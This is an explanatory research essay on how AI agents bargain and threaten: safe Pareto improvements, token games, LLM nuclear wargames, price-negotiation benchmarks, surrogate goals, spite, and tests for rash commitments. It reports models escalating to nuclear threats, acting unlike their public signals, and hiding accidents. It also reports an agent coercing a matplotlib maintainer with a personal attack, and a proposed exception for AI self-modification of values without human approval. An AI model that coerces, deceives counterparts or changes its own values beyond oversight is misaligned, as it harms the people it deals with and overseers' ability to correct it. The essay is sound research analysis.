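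| Choices | Payoffs in the original dispute | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Country 1 sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Country 2 sends its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every payoff *v* in the original game becomes 0.6*v* + 2. The paper lists −5.5 for two navies, but its formula gives −4. The countries can achieve −4 by a coin toss between the outcome with two announcements and the outcome with two navies. They achieve the payoffs of 5 and 2 by a lottery between two outcomes in which both claim the full seaway, which neither would have risked alone. In these outcomes one country gets 8 and the other −1, because controlling more of the seaway brings growing returns.

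The formula also keeps the countries from becoming bolder. In both games, each country writes "navy" 3 times in 13, or about 23% of the time, in the equilibrium where they choose at random. The clash is less harmful, but the advantage of winning over other outcomes has shrunk in proportion. No representative has to pretend that a mild loss is severe. This assumes that the countries respond only to the payoffs and don't, for instance, take a contest on paper less seriously than a real one.

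This method needs spare value, such as the gains from the full seaway. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, discuss an ordinary game of Chicken that has none. A player gets 5 by winning, 1 by yielding to a player who holds firm, 3 if both yield and −9 in a crash. In the two outcomes with a winner, neither player can get more without the other getting less, so the formula must leave the payoffs of 5 and 1 unchanged. The only formula that does this leaves every other payoff unchanged too, including the −9 for a crash.

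Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this problem by bringing in an outside investor. The players promise that, whatever moves they write in the token game, they will actually choose an outcome worth 6 in total, the most the game offers. If their written moves result in a crash, they must pay the investor 24, which leaves them with a total of −18, the same as in a real crash. The players sell the investor this contract before they play and split the proceeds equally.

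If the investor expects each player to hold firm one time in six, a crash on paper has a 1 in 36 chance, and the contract is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. At that price, the players' average total rises from 5.33 to 6. They must not learn the price before they play, because they could infer something from it about how the investor expects them to behave. The scheme assumes the players can pay any amount. A party could hardly pay enough to make its loss equal to the destruction of its cities, so the scheme seems better suited to commercial disputes than to catastrophic ones.

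To compare the methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs and three to nine actions per player. Changing the representatives' goals made an SPI possible in 6.4% of the games, plain token games in 9.0%, and token games in which the players could also pay each other in 46.3%. Random games don't resemble real negotiations, so these percentages are useful for comparing the methods but not for predicting how often AI systems could use them.

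Payments create more opportunities for improvement, but they also let the players shift gains from one to the other, which gives them more to bargain over. In 71% of the games where token games with payments worked, only one of the players could gain. When both could gain, they preferred different SPIs about 63% of the time. With altered goals, by contrast, both players preferred the same SPI in about 97% of the games where one existed.

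## How do today's AI models behave when they bargain and threaten?

Whether a safe Pareto improvement helps depends on what the parties would have done without it, including how much they would have demanded and whether they would have backed down. We can't work this out from theory for a particular AI system, but researchers can watch language models make such choices in simulated crises and sales.

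In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 play against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both leaders assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then publicly signaled what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the signal. Neither saw the other's choice until both had chosen.

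The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their starting positions, eleven applied diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure, and ten involved nuclear weapons. The models saw only a description of each action, not the number the simulation assigned to it. These numbers ran from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for an attack on the opponent's capital and population centres. A first tactical strike was 450, and a threat to destroy cities was 850. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one and showed this only to the side whose action it had changed.

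### What the 95% figure counts

Accounts of the experiment disagree about its best-known result. According to *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, an announcement from Payne's university, King's College London, the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, write that at least one side engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games, and that tactical nuclear use also occurred in 95%.

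Payne reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of the games, and at least one side did so in all of them. At least one side also crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was the game between two copies of GPT-5.2, which lasted 40 turns, and in which neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

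The second result may slightly overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne counts every action numbered 450 or higher as crossing the threshold for tactical use, but the options at 850 and 950 are worded as threats. A model that jumped straight to threatening cities would therefore count as having used a tactical weapon. Payne mentions three strategic threats that were given less weight in the scoring because nobody had yet crossed the nuclear threshold, so a few games may have had no nuclear strike.

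Models threatened cities or went further in 76% of the games. Three games, all with deadlines, reached full strategic nuclear war, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation's accidents escalated its choices (a final warning and a campaign of tactical strikes) to that level.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
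| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Crossed the threshold for tactical use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached a threat against cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Actions that matched the public signal | 72% | 50% | 75% |

The wins are from games between different models. Claude built trust with minor moves, matching its signals 84% of the time at the lower levels of the escalation ladder. When it chose an action between a nuclear demonstration and a tactical strike, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Gemini was unpredictable at every level and described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool.

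GPT-5.2 changed most when there was a deadline. Without one, it signalled and showed restraint, and lost every game against the other models. A deadline raised its median peak on the ladder from 175 to 900. In one twelve-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. Its record of backing down had made Claude confident just before GPT-5.2 escalated, which is one way that two sides in Chicken can end up crashing.

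### Threats and concessions

No model chose any of the eight concessions, though models that were losing sometimes reduced their level of violence. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices.

Threats seldom led the opponent to de-escalate. Payne counted 285 conditional threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the opponent lowered its level of escalation on the next turn after 27% of them. It did so after 25% of nuclear-level actions in general, and after either 18% or 14% of actions at or above the threshold for tactical nuclear use (Payne gives both figures). GPT-5.2 made 241 of the conditional threats and Claude made 34, but their success rates were almost the same, at 27% and 29%.

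We can't tell from these figures whether the threats had any effect, because Payne gives no comparable rate for turns that followed no threat. If opponents also de-escalated on a quarter of those turns, the threats achieved nothing. An opponent can also de-escalate without giving in to a demand.

Accidents, which happened in 18 of the 21 games, made matters worse. The side responsible always knew its action was unintended, and the instructions prompted the models to consider saying so, but none ever did. Their opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a similar danger, retaliation for an attack that never happened, but here one side could have cleared up the mistake.

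### What the experiment can support

Panda and Reddie, a nuclear policy analyst and a wargaming researcher, object that it is a category error to treat games between language models as wargames. Wargames are for studying human judgement under pressure, and a game without people produces data only about the models. They also suggest that the models escalate because of the material they can learn from. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in order to deter others, and little of the available material explains how to accept defeat.

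The first objection is sound, but it applies to using the games to learn about people. Someone who wants to know how AI systems would behave towards each other needs data about models. The second is plausible, which is all Panda and Reddie claim, but it doesn't easily explain why three models presumably trained on much of the same literature behaved so differently. Panda and Reddie also credit Payne with the hypothesis that training on human feedback makes models eager to escalate, when he suggests nearly the opposite. He thinks this training may have made GPT-5.2 more restrained, and that a deadline could then overcome that restraint.

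The instructions and the scoring are a more serious problem, and Panda and Reddie don't discuss them. One scenario told the models that backing down would make their allies defect. Another said that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". A third said that the nuclear taboo exists for good reason, but that all options must be considered when the alternative is national annihilation. Models that escalate under such instructions may be following the scenario as much as any inclination of their own.

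The scoring rewarded escalation too. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and a side won outright if it led by 5 points. In the game between two copies of Claude, one copy was almost 4 points behind on turn 5. Two turns later, it made a nuclear threat against cities while the other copy made a lesser nuclear threat, and it won immediately. Nuclear exchanges reduced both sides' forces, but the result still depended on territory.

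Payne's games had no equivalent of Fearon's bargaining range, because one side's gain in territory was always the other's loss and nothing rewarded a settlement. A concession moved a player closer to defeat. The models' refusal to concede is therefore weak evidence about what they would do if both sides could benefit from a compromise.

The overall rates are also imprecise because they come from 21 games. If we treat the games as independent, 20 out of 21 is compatible with a true rate from about 76% to almost 100%. The change in GPT-5.2's behavior is harder to attribute to chance. Against other models, it crossed the tactical threshold in one of four games without a deadline and in all eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

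However, the games with deadlines also had different stories, several of them about national survival, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories. GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in both of its games in one deadline scenario, a contest over mining permits, so talk of annihilation can't be the whole explanation. But the models in that scenario were also told that the winner would take everything, which could have had the same effect as the deadline.

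Comparisons between the models are more reliable than the absolute rates, because all three faced the same rules and each kept its distinctive style on either side of the conflict. We can conclude that a model that looks restrained in one setting may not be restrained in another, but not that AI systems would use nuclear weapons in 95% of crises.

### Other nuclear tests

In the best-known earlier study, from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented nations in a wargame. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results: most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and some fell into arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. Since then, researchers have tested much newer models, recorded the models' announcements separately from their actions, and asked the same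 question many times to see whether the answer is stable.

Jensen and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the country in charge and the wording, and asked every version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nuclear use alone made up less than 2% of each model's answers in these scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

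These rates look much lower than Payne's, but they are per answer and his are per game. An average game in his tournament had about 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of the games would include at least one. A low rate per decision is therefore less reassuring for a system that makes many decisions in a long dispute.

The answers also varied between attempts. All five attempts produced the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. A rival that tested such a model once would learn little about what it would do next time. But a more consistent model is not necessarily more restrained. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers about escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

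Jensen and colleagues then repeated a small sample of prompts with "none of the above" as an added option. In the arms control scenarios, which otherwise offered only cooperation or refusal, the models chose "none of the above" in 14 of 24 answers. In all 14, they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. The models may therefore be more inclined to bargain than their answers to fixed-choice prompts suggest.

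*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) shows how much small changes in wording can matter. In what the prompt called an academic game, nine models each advised the only country with nuclear weapons. A launch would guarantee victory without retaliation, and the prompt didn't mention casualties. GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 English runs of a scenario in which its side was already certain to win. The same model never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war in Payne's games, where the opponent could strike back.

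In the same scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to reason only in English, the rate rose to 93%. With an instruction to reason only in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%. Predicting from these tests how Claude would treat an opponent would therefore require knowing which language it would reason in and whether it had been told to use that language.

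### Ordinary bargaining

Language models usually reach a deal when they haggle over prices. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports tests in which frontier models played buyers and sellers. Some price would always have benefited both sides, so each negotiation that ended without a deal was a bargaining failure, though a small one. OpenAI's o3 reached a deal in 98.0% of its negotiations as a buyer and 95.6% as a seller. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 96.7% as a buyer and 91.7% as a seller, the lowest rate for any seller.

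These failures can be a side effect of bargaining well. As a seller, Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded slowly. It failed to reach a deal in one negotiation in twelve but kept 72.6% of the surplus in the others. Counting failures as zero, it averaged roughly 67% of the surplus, while a seller that always agreed to an even split would get 50%, so the model's owner gains from this style despite the lost deals. If each failure instead cost the seller twice the surplus at stake, the two styles would do about equally well, and at any higher cost the even split would do better. A model that learned to bargain where failure does little harm could bargain the same way in disputes where failure does more.

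A high rate of agreement can also hide exploitation. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the buyer that conceded most readily, made many deals, but most were bad for its owner, and it kept only 24.3% of the surplus.

Other deadlocks look more like incompetence than calculated risk. In the simulated consumer sales of *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), most deadlocks occurred because agents fixated on continuing to negotiate. Buyers often kept pushing for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum. These buyers didn't recognise that they had stopped making progress, although a buyer can have good reason to doubt a seller's stated minimum.

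Torges worried that systems from different developers would find it harder to agree, and *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) provides some evidence of this. Models generally reached more deals with opponents from their own series than with others, though GPT-4o mini was an exception. Deals were also rarer when the seller had a monopoly and when the buyer began with a poor opinion of the seller. Several of the models, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old, and we can't tell from the pattern alone whether shared training, similar ability or something else caused it.

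Sharing a developer did not guarantee peace in Payne's games. Two copies of Claude escalated to nuclear weapons on turn 4 and two copies of Gemini did so on turn 1. The Claude game ended on turn 7. Similar models may agree more easily on a price, where both can gain, than on sharing a territory that only one can win.

The people who instruct an agent also affect how it bargains. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues held a competition in which people submitted prompts for negotiating agents. They found that warmth was important to success. Agents with more dominant prompts tended to get more value from the agreements they reached, but dominance had no significant effect on most other results. A user who compares agents only on the terms of completed deals may therefore choose a more dominant agent than a user who also counts the deals that fell through.

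When a sale falls through, both sides normally end up where they started, so these experiments provide little evidence about threats. Anderson reports a more relevant case, in which Claude threatened rival businesses in Vending Bench Arena. But that market was also simulated, and a model's behavior in a test is at best indirect evidence of how often deployed agents threaten one another.

### If the models could bind themselves

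The models in these tests could announce a demand or a threat, but they couldn't bind themselves to it. A leader in Payne's games, for example, could threaten retaliation and choose a milder action on the same turn. Clifton's analysis predicts that threats made without a commitment will fail, so it would not be surprising if most of these did. Verifiable threats might succeed more often. Running the same test with a real commitment device could therefore produce more concessions, or more disasters if both sides used it at once.

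Success in the price negotiations also depended on being free to back down from an offer. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its own cost, far above any other model, and then came down far enough to close nearly every deal. If its opening price had been binding, it would have lost every sale to a buyer who valued the goods at less than that price. Success at haggling is therefore poor evidence that a model would avoid a commitment race, because that takes knowing which demands not to lock in.

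More capable systems could behave better or worse. A system that predicted its rivals better than GPT-5.2 did might avoid some clashes, but it might also identify more reliably which rivals it could bully. None of these experiments included a model released after mid-2026, so they don't cover the strongest systems now in use. The exact rates are also unlikely to hold for systems that can make binding commitments.

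The models' sensitivity to context matters more for systems with commitment devices. GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive when time was running out, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its decision depending on the language of its reasoning. Today such a change affects one answer, and the model may choose differently on the next attempt. A system with a commitment device could make an aggressive choice under a deadline and be unable to reverse it.

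## What can be built into AI models now to prevent such conflicts?

A developer can influence how a model responds to threats through the model's instructions, its training and the software around it. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) used all three to give language models a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what the principal values. They knew of no earlier experiment on the idea.

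The surrogate goal was to prevent people from burning money. Suppose a competitor tells Bob's AI agent that it will spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. If the agent minds the burning of $100 as much as the adverts, the competitor can threaten to burn the money instead, which would do Bob no harm. The agent has to give in to both threats equally often and otherwise behave as it did without the surrogate goal.

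### Threats to burn money

Oesterheld and colleagues tested this on 101 scenarios, which GPT-4 wrote and the researchers filtered and corrected. In one of them, a fraudulent company offers a restaurant owner a place in its business directory for a large fee, and he declines. In the ordinary version, the company says it will spread damaging rumours unless he pays, and the text states what this would cost the company. In the surrogate version, it instead threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas, which the model should ignore. The model had to recommend giving in or refusing, and the researchers collected 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often it recommended giving in.

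The simplest method was to prompt the model with an explanation of surrogate goals, an instruction to adopt one, and examples of how to tell surrogate threats from ordinary threats and from texts without a threat.

Another method split the task into three steps. The model first checked whether someone in the text was threatening to burn their own banknotes. If so, the model rewrote the threat in a new conversation as the ordinary threat it replaced. In a third conversation, the model answered the rewritten text without seeing any mention of surrogate goals. The steps were separated because a model that knows the threat is only to burn money may refuse, since its user has nothing to lose. If the first two steps worked perfectly, the model would give in to both kinds of threat at the same rate. In a variant, a model that the researchers had trained on 71 of the scenarios did the rewriting.

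The last method was *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on examples of the desired answers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32. In one version, they trained the model to give each threat to burn money the same answer it had given to the matching ordinary threat. These answers never mentioned burning, which might have confused the model, but this version worked surprisingly well, and better than training the model on answers from the more powerful GPT-4.

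### How closely the answers matched

For each scenario, let *p* be how often the original model gives in to the ordinary threat, and *q* how often the altered model gives in to the surrogate threat. Oesterheld and colleagues measure success by the average of (*q* − *p*)² over all scenarios, which should be close to zero. If a model gives in to the ordinary threat 80% of the time and to the surrogate threat 70% of the time, that scenario contributes 0.01. Because the differences are squared, giving in too often in one scenario can't cancel out giving in too rarely in another.

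With only 20 answers per scenario, chance produces differences of its own. If a model gave in to both threats exactly half of the time, the squared difference between the two observed rates would still average 0.025, which looks like a gap of about 16 percentage points. The researchers therefore subtract an estimate of this noise. If *X* and *Y* are the observed rates, *s*X² and *s*Y² the sample variances of the answers, and *n* the number of answers to each threat, their estimate for one scenario is

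(*X* − *Y*)² − *s*X²/*n* − *s*Y²/*n*.

This is right on average, but it can come out negative when the true difference is close to zero.

Fine-tuning gave the closest match, the three-step method came a close second, and the plain prompt did much worse. The evidence that both methods beat a plain prompt is stronger than the evidence that fine-tuning beats the three-step method. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and with that model the three-step method gave usable answers in just 55 of the 101 scenarios, because the model often refused to rewrite the threat. The small gap between the two methods could therefore come from the models rather than the methods.

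Even a small mismatch can change which threat a threatener makes. A true average of 0.001 would correspond to a difference of about 3 percentage points. In Clifton's threat game, if a target gave in to ordinary threats 80% of the time but to surrogate threats only 77% of the time, the threatener would go back to threatening what the principal values, unless carrying out a surrogate threat reduced its payoff by about 1.1 or less, instead of 2.

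An average can also hide a large difference in a rare scenario. The same 0.001 could come from a difference of 3 points in every scenario, or from a difference of 32 points in one scenario out of a hundred and none in the rest. An opponent that found such an exception could keep exploiting it.

### Side effects

An agent with this surrogate goal shouldn't start campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. To check for such effects, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 1,216 scenarios without threats in which the model could act to stop money from burning. Some were deliberately confusing, such as one in which a bush fire "threatens" a house with money inside. They compared the model's choices before and after each change.

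| Method | Approximate change in the model's choices |
|---|---|
| Three steps | 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Plain prompt, with step-by-step reasoning | A little over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | About 9% |
| Plain prompt, without reasoning | More than 10% |

Oesterheld and colleagues think the last figure would be unacceptable in most circumstances. The three-step method does well here because the model answers the original text as if it had no surrogate goal whenever the first step detects no threat to burn money, so only a false alarm can change its behaviour.

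Unlike the plain prompt, fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged. They had little or no effect on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The plain prompt made Claude 3 Opus much worse at some of these tests, apparently because it refused more questions. GPT-4 scored about as well with the plain prompt as without it, but refused far more often to say whether it agreed with statements about values and personality. Overall, Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method.

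### What the experiment leaves open

The models date from 2023 and 2024, although the paper came out in April 2026. Newer models may follow the plain prompt better or respond differently to threats in the first place.

The researchers had to adjust the prompts before testing. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which makes a surrogate goal trivial to implement because the model already treats both kinds of threat alike. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. The researchers suspect that human writing contains few truly pointless threats, since someone who threatens to bake nine very salty loaves of bread probably has reason to think the other person minds. Some models also took "burning money" to mean wasting it.

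The final instructions were never to give in to silly or ineffective threats and always to give in to highly effective ones, with examples of each. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a developer can make a model copy a pattern of concessions from one kind of threat to another, but weak evidence about how often models give in without such instructions.

The models could only give in or refuse. A real target of hostile adverts could also run adverts of its own, and it's unclear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be. An ordinary threat might also involve a third party that burning money wouldn't affect. In such cases, the three-step method would need a way to translate the response as well as the threat.

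The experiment tested only the target's side, since nobody in it had to choose which threat to make. A threatener would also have to believe that the agent really cares about burnt money. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. This could show whether small mismatches matter in practice, but not whether a threatener would trust an agent whose workings it couldn't inspect.

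The three-step method may be easier to inspect than fine-tuning, because part of the surrogate goal is in ordinary software rather than in the model's weights. DiGiovanni suggests a similar separation for renegotiation, where one part of the software stores the original demand and another decides whether to renegotiate. But the owner can also remove such software, so the other side would need assurance that it will stay in place.

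### Tests for rash commitments

A surrogate goal may come too late for a system that has already made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni's April 2026 agenda therefore proposes testing whether models make or recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, including when the user asks for such a commitment.

Other proposed tests would measure a model's understanding by checking whether it suggests a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) where one is clearly advisable, whether it can recognise one, and whether it misjudges what other parties would have reason to do. A model would also fail if it made a high-stakes decision without looking for relevant information when it had the time and tools, or if it treated a question that experts dispute as settled. The tests would begin with ordinary chats, move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to subagents, and end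 in richer simulations. DiGiovanni also wants to see whether models do better when simply given good material about SPIs to read.

The plan focuses on clear mistakes because broader changes to how models bargain could have large unwanted effects. For example, a model that learned to delay every commitment might also delay adopting a surrogate goal, which arguably has to come before other bargaining commitments.

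There are few results so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on the Center's first tests of whether models will make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs, but gives no failure rates. It also says the Center's very limited capacity is holding the work back. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, describes how to continue the tests and what should count as an unambiguous failure. The April agenda itself reports only an anecdotal finding that models mostly reasoned poorly about SPIs, even with a lot of background material.

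DiGiovanni thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, so finding them would take many tests. If a model made a rash commitment in 1% of such cases, a tester who tried 100 independent cases would miss the problem 37% of the time, and one who tried 300 would miss it 5% of the time. A low failure rate is also less reassuring here than in most tests, because a single binding commitment could cause a disaster.

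### Rules that rule out later remedies

Developers could accidentally prevent an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal to make later threats less harmful. In DiGiovanni's example, a developer worried about misalignment strictly forbids its system to change its own values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone, nobody could approve the change. The example matters most to people who, like the Center, worry about the suffering that AI systems could still cause after such a war.

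DiGiovanni proposes an exception for cases where the change is a surrogate goal and the system can't possibly consult a human. The agenda describes the added risk of misalignment as minimal, but that depends on the system judging both conditions correctly with no human to check. A developer could avoid needing the exception by approving a surrogate goal in advance, but would then have to choose one that suits unforeseen disputes.

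A system might also keep the ability to use an SPI but leave its rivals without a reason to join, either by acting too soon or by waiting too long. DiGiovanni points out that if an SPI is harder to make attractive once another party has moved first, a system could lose the chance by committing too late. Keeping options open is therefore not the same as waiting, and researchers don't yet know enough about these incentives to say when a system should act.

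For now, the Center plans to collect scenarios in which developers or early AI systems rule out SPIs, turn them into a short checklist of warning signs, and explain the problem to technical staff at AI companies. Those staff could take easy precautions, such as including good material on SPIs in training data. DiGiovanni accepts that the checklist may be of little use, because the main danger could be commitment races, which are hard to influence, or ignorance, which good information could fix without a checklist.

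Early rules may also last longer than their writers expect. *Stickiness in AI behavioral design* argues that the standards developers set for today's models will strongly influence later ones by default. Far more capable systems that run for much longer could then follow rules written for weaker predecessors. If this is right, a careless rule about commitments would be easier to correct now than later. However, the argument depends on how developers are likely to behave, and they do revise their rules.

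### Spite and the wish to punish

A spiteful agent treats another party's loss as a gain. Even a moderate amount of spite can make a commitment device unnecessary. Suppose the threatener in Clifton's game values each unit the target loses at *s* units of its own. Carrying out the threat costs the threatener 2 and the target 10, so after a refusal it is worth

−2 + 10*s*

to the threatener. If *s* is above 0.2, the threatener wants to carry out the threat anyway, and a target that knows this has every reason to believe it.

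Spite also leaves less room for a deal. In the earlier dispute over a prize worth 100, the bargaining range was 20 wide. If each side subtracts *s* times the other's payoff from its own, the range shrinks to

20 × (1 − *s*)/(1 + *s*).

It is about 7 when *s* is 0.5, and it disappears when *s* is 1.

The Center on Long-Term Risk studies how traits such as spite, sadism and a readiness to punish arise in language models, and how to steer models away from them. It groups traits that tend to occur together into *personas*, because personas may help predict how a model will behave in situations unlike its training. In summer 2026 the Center decided to concentrate on malevolent personas.

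The Center on Long-Term Risk lists a result about unwanted traits in general. In *inoculation prompting*, developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait. They hope the model will link the trait to the instruction and not show it otherwise. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz and colleagues report that similar instructions can still bring out the unwanted trait later, and that wanted traits become weaker under ordinary prompts.

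Their remedy is to pair examples they are confident are safe with varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait. The trait then appeared no more often than in a comparison based on clean data. Safe examples making up 5% of the data were enough, provided the researchers repeated them until they filled a quarter of the training. The method could help a developer whose training data contains some spiteful behaviour, but this result doesn't show that it works for spite.

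An AI agent has already used coercion outside tests. Anthropic (2026) describes how a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected code from an autonomous agent, which then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. We can't tell from one such case whether an agent is spiteful or merely chose a nasty way to pursue its goal. A surrogate goal would not have helped, because surrogate goals change how an agent responds to threats, and this agent was the aggressor.

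Removing a model's every inclination to punish may invite exploitation, but training it to resist exploitation can go too far, as seems to have happened with Claude in Vending Bench Arena. Developers would want a system that turns down bad deals but has no inclination to harm the other side. They could test for this by letting a model give up some of its own reward to harm an opponent when nobody will ever learn of it. The punishment couldn't deter anyone, so a model that still chose it would have some other motive, such as spite or a strict idea of what the opponent deserved.

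### Training agents together

In 2020 Clifton listed the effects of different kinds of multi-agent training as an open research topic. Agents that learn by trial and error may follow rules of thumb that no simple goal describes, so a developer can't use their intended goals to predict how they will bargain. The proposed remedy is to train agents with one another and reward behaviour that avoids conflict.

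*CoopEval* reports that recent models consistently defect in social dilemmas played only once, whether or not they reason first. It also cites studies in which models with stronger reasoning cooperated less. This may not be a flaw, since a model that always cooperated in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma would be easy to exploit. *CoopEval* therefore compares mechanisms that change the game so that rational players have reason to cooperate. Training models to cooperate might work better alongside such mechanisms than in place of them.

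Researchers have begun to build environments where AI models can practice negotiating. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* presents a simulated market for training open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and for testing frontier models. The market separates binding offers from ordinary messages, so a program can score each negotiation automatically.

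When a sale falls through, a model loses only the gains it would have made, so practicing on sales alone could teach it to hold out for a better price. To teach caution in more dangerous disputes, training would also have to include disputes in which the losses from failing to agree far exceed the value of the deal.

A language model that practised bargaining only with copies of itself might do badly with unfamiliar partners, as Stastny and colleagues' small agents did. Practising with other companies' models could expose this weakness, but rival developers would have to give each other enough access to their models.

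## Can the work wait for more capable AI, and could it do harm?

Very few people work on these remedies, and AI systems may soon be better at the work than they are. A system that could wage a ruinous war would have to be good at predicting opponents and planning ahead, and it could use the same abilities to avoid the war. A misaligned system has little reason to help people correct its goals, but even one with terrible goals has a reason to prevent bargaining failures, because every party to such a failure would have preferred some deal.

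Later systems will also know things that researchers today have to guess, such as which commitment devices work and who the rivals are. They could read everything people have written about bargaining, then think about it more than a handful of researchers could in decades. If so, people should work on alignment, which they can't leave to misaligned systems, and let later systems work out how to bargain.

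In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni also expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but finds many of the usual arguments for this unconvincing and overconfident.

### Why capable systems might still get it wrong

DiGiovanni doubts that ordinary progress in AI will necessarily produce careful reasoning about unfamiliar kinds of bargaining. A system can become excellent at programming because it finds out when its programs fail, but it can't learn to handle commitment races this way if its first serious mistake leaves no chance to try again. Skill at solving the Prisoner's Dilemma may not carry over either, because the parties in a commitment race want different cooperative outcomes.

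Greater intelligence may not solve the problem. Two updateless agents can crash in a game of Chicken because of what each believed before it learned about the other. A smarter agent would reason better from its initial beliefs, but it would still need initial beliefs to reason from. DiGiovanni adds that attitudes to decision theory don't correct themselves, so later systems may inherit the attitudes of earlier systems or of people. This is plausible because a system has to judge any new decision theory by standards it already holds.

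A very capable system would also know all this, so the reply is strongest for the first systems that can make binding commitments. Those systems may understand commitment races no better than human specialists do.

DiGiovanni's other reply is that wise systems may not be the ones who decide. A government could order its system never to back down, or an early system could bind its successor to a demand before anyone has thought it through. The successor might see the mistake and be unable to undo it. Clifton likewise doubts that AI systems will bargain peacefully by default. Clifton does not expect people to be systematically rational when they dictate how a system bargains, and some training methods could give independent systems human-like rules of thumb.

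Waiting is therefore safe only if the systems come to understand commitments before anyone makes one that matters. Some preparations may also have to start early, because Clifton suggests that engineers' choices about which parts of a system others can inspect may determine which peaceful strategies are available later. Even if nobody rules out safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), the systems may adopt them only after a conflict has begun. DiGiovanni's agenda emphasizes this danger less, because asking developers to keep an option open is less controversial than asking them to use it.

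### A small change to a large risk

DiGiovanni thinks it likely, but not overwhelmingly likely, that AI systems will use SPIs without any help. The case for working on SPIs is therefore that the work would modestly raise this already high probability, and that the stakes are very large.

An invented calculation shows how this works. Let *c* be the chance that powerful systems would fall into a disastrous conflict that an SPI could prevent, *u* the chance that they will use one anyway, *r* the share of the remaining gap that research closes, and *L* the loss from the disaster. The research then prevents an average loss of

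*c* × (1 − *u*) × *r* × *L*.

Suppose *c* is 2%, *u* is 90% and *r* is 1%. The research then lowers the probability of disaster by 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 50,000. If the disaster would kill eight billion people, the research saves 160,000 lives in expectation. If the disaster would only cost two companies $10 billion, the expected benefit is $200,000, which may be less than the cost of the research.

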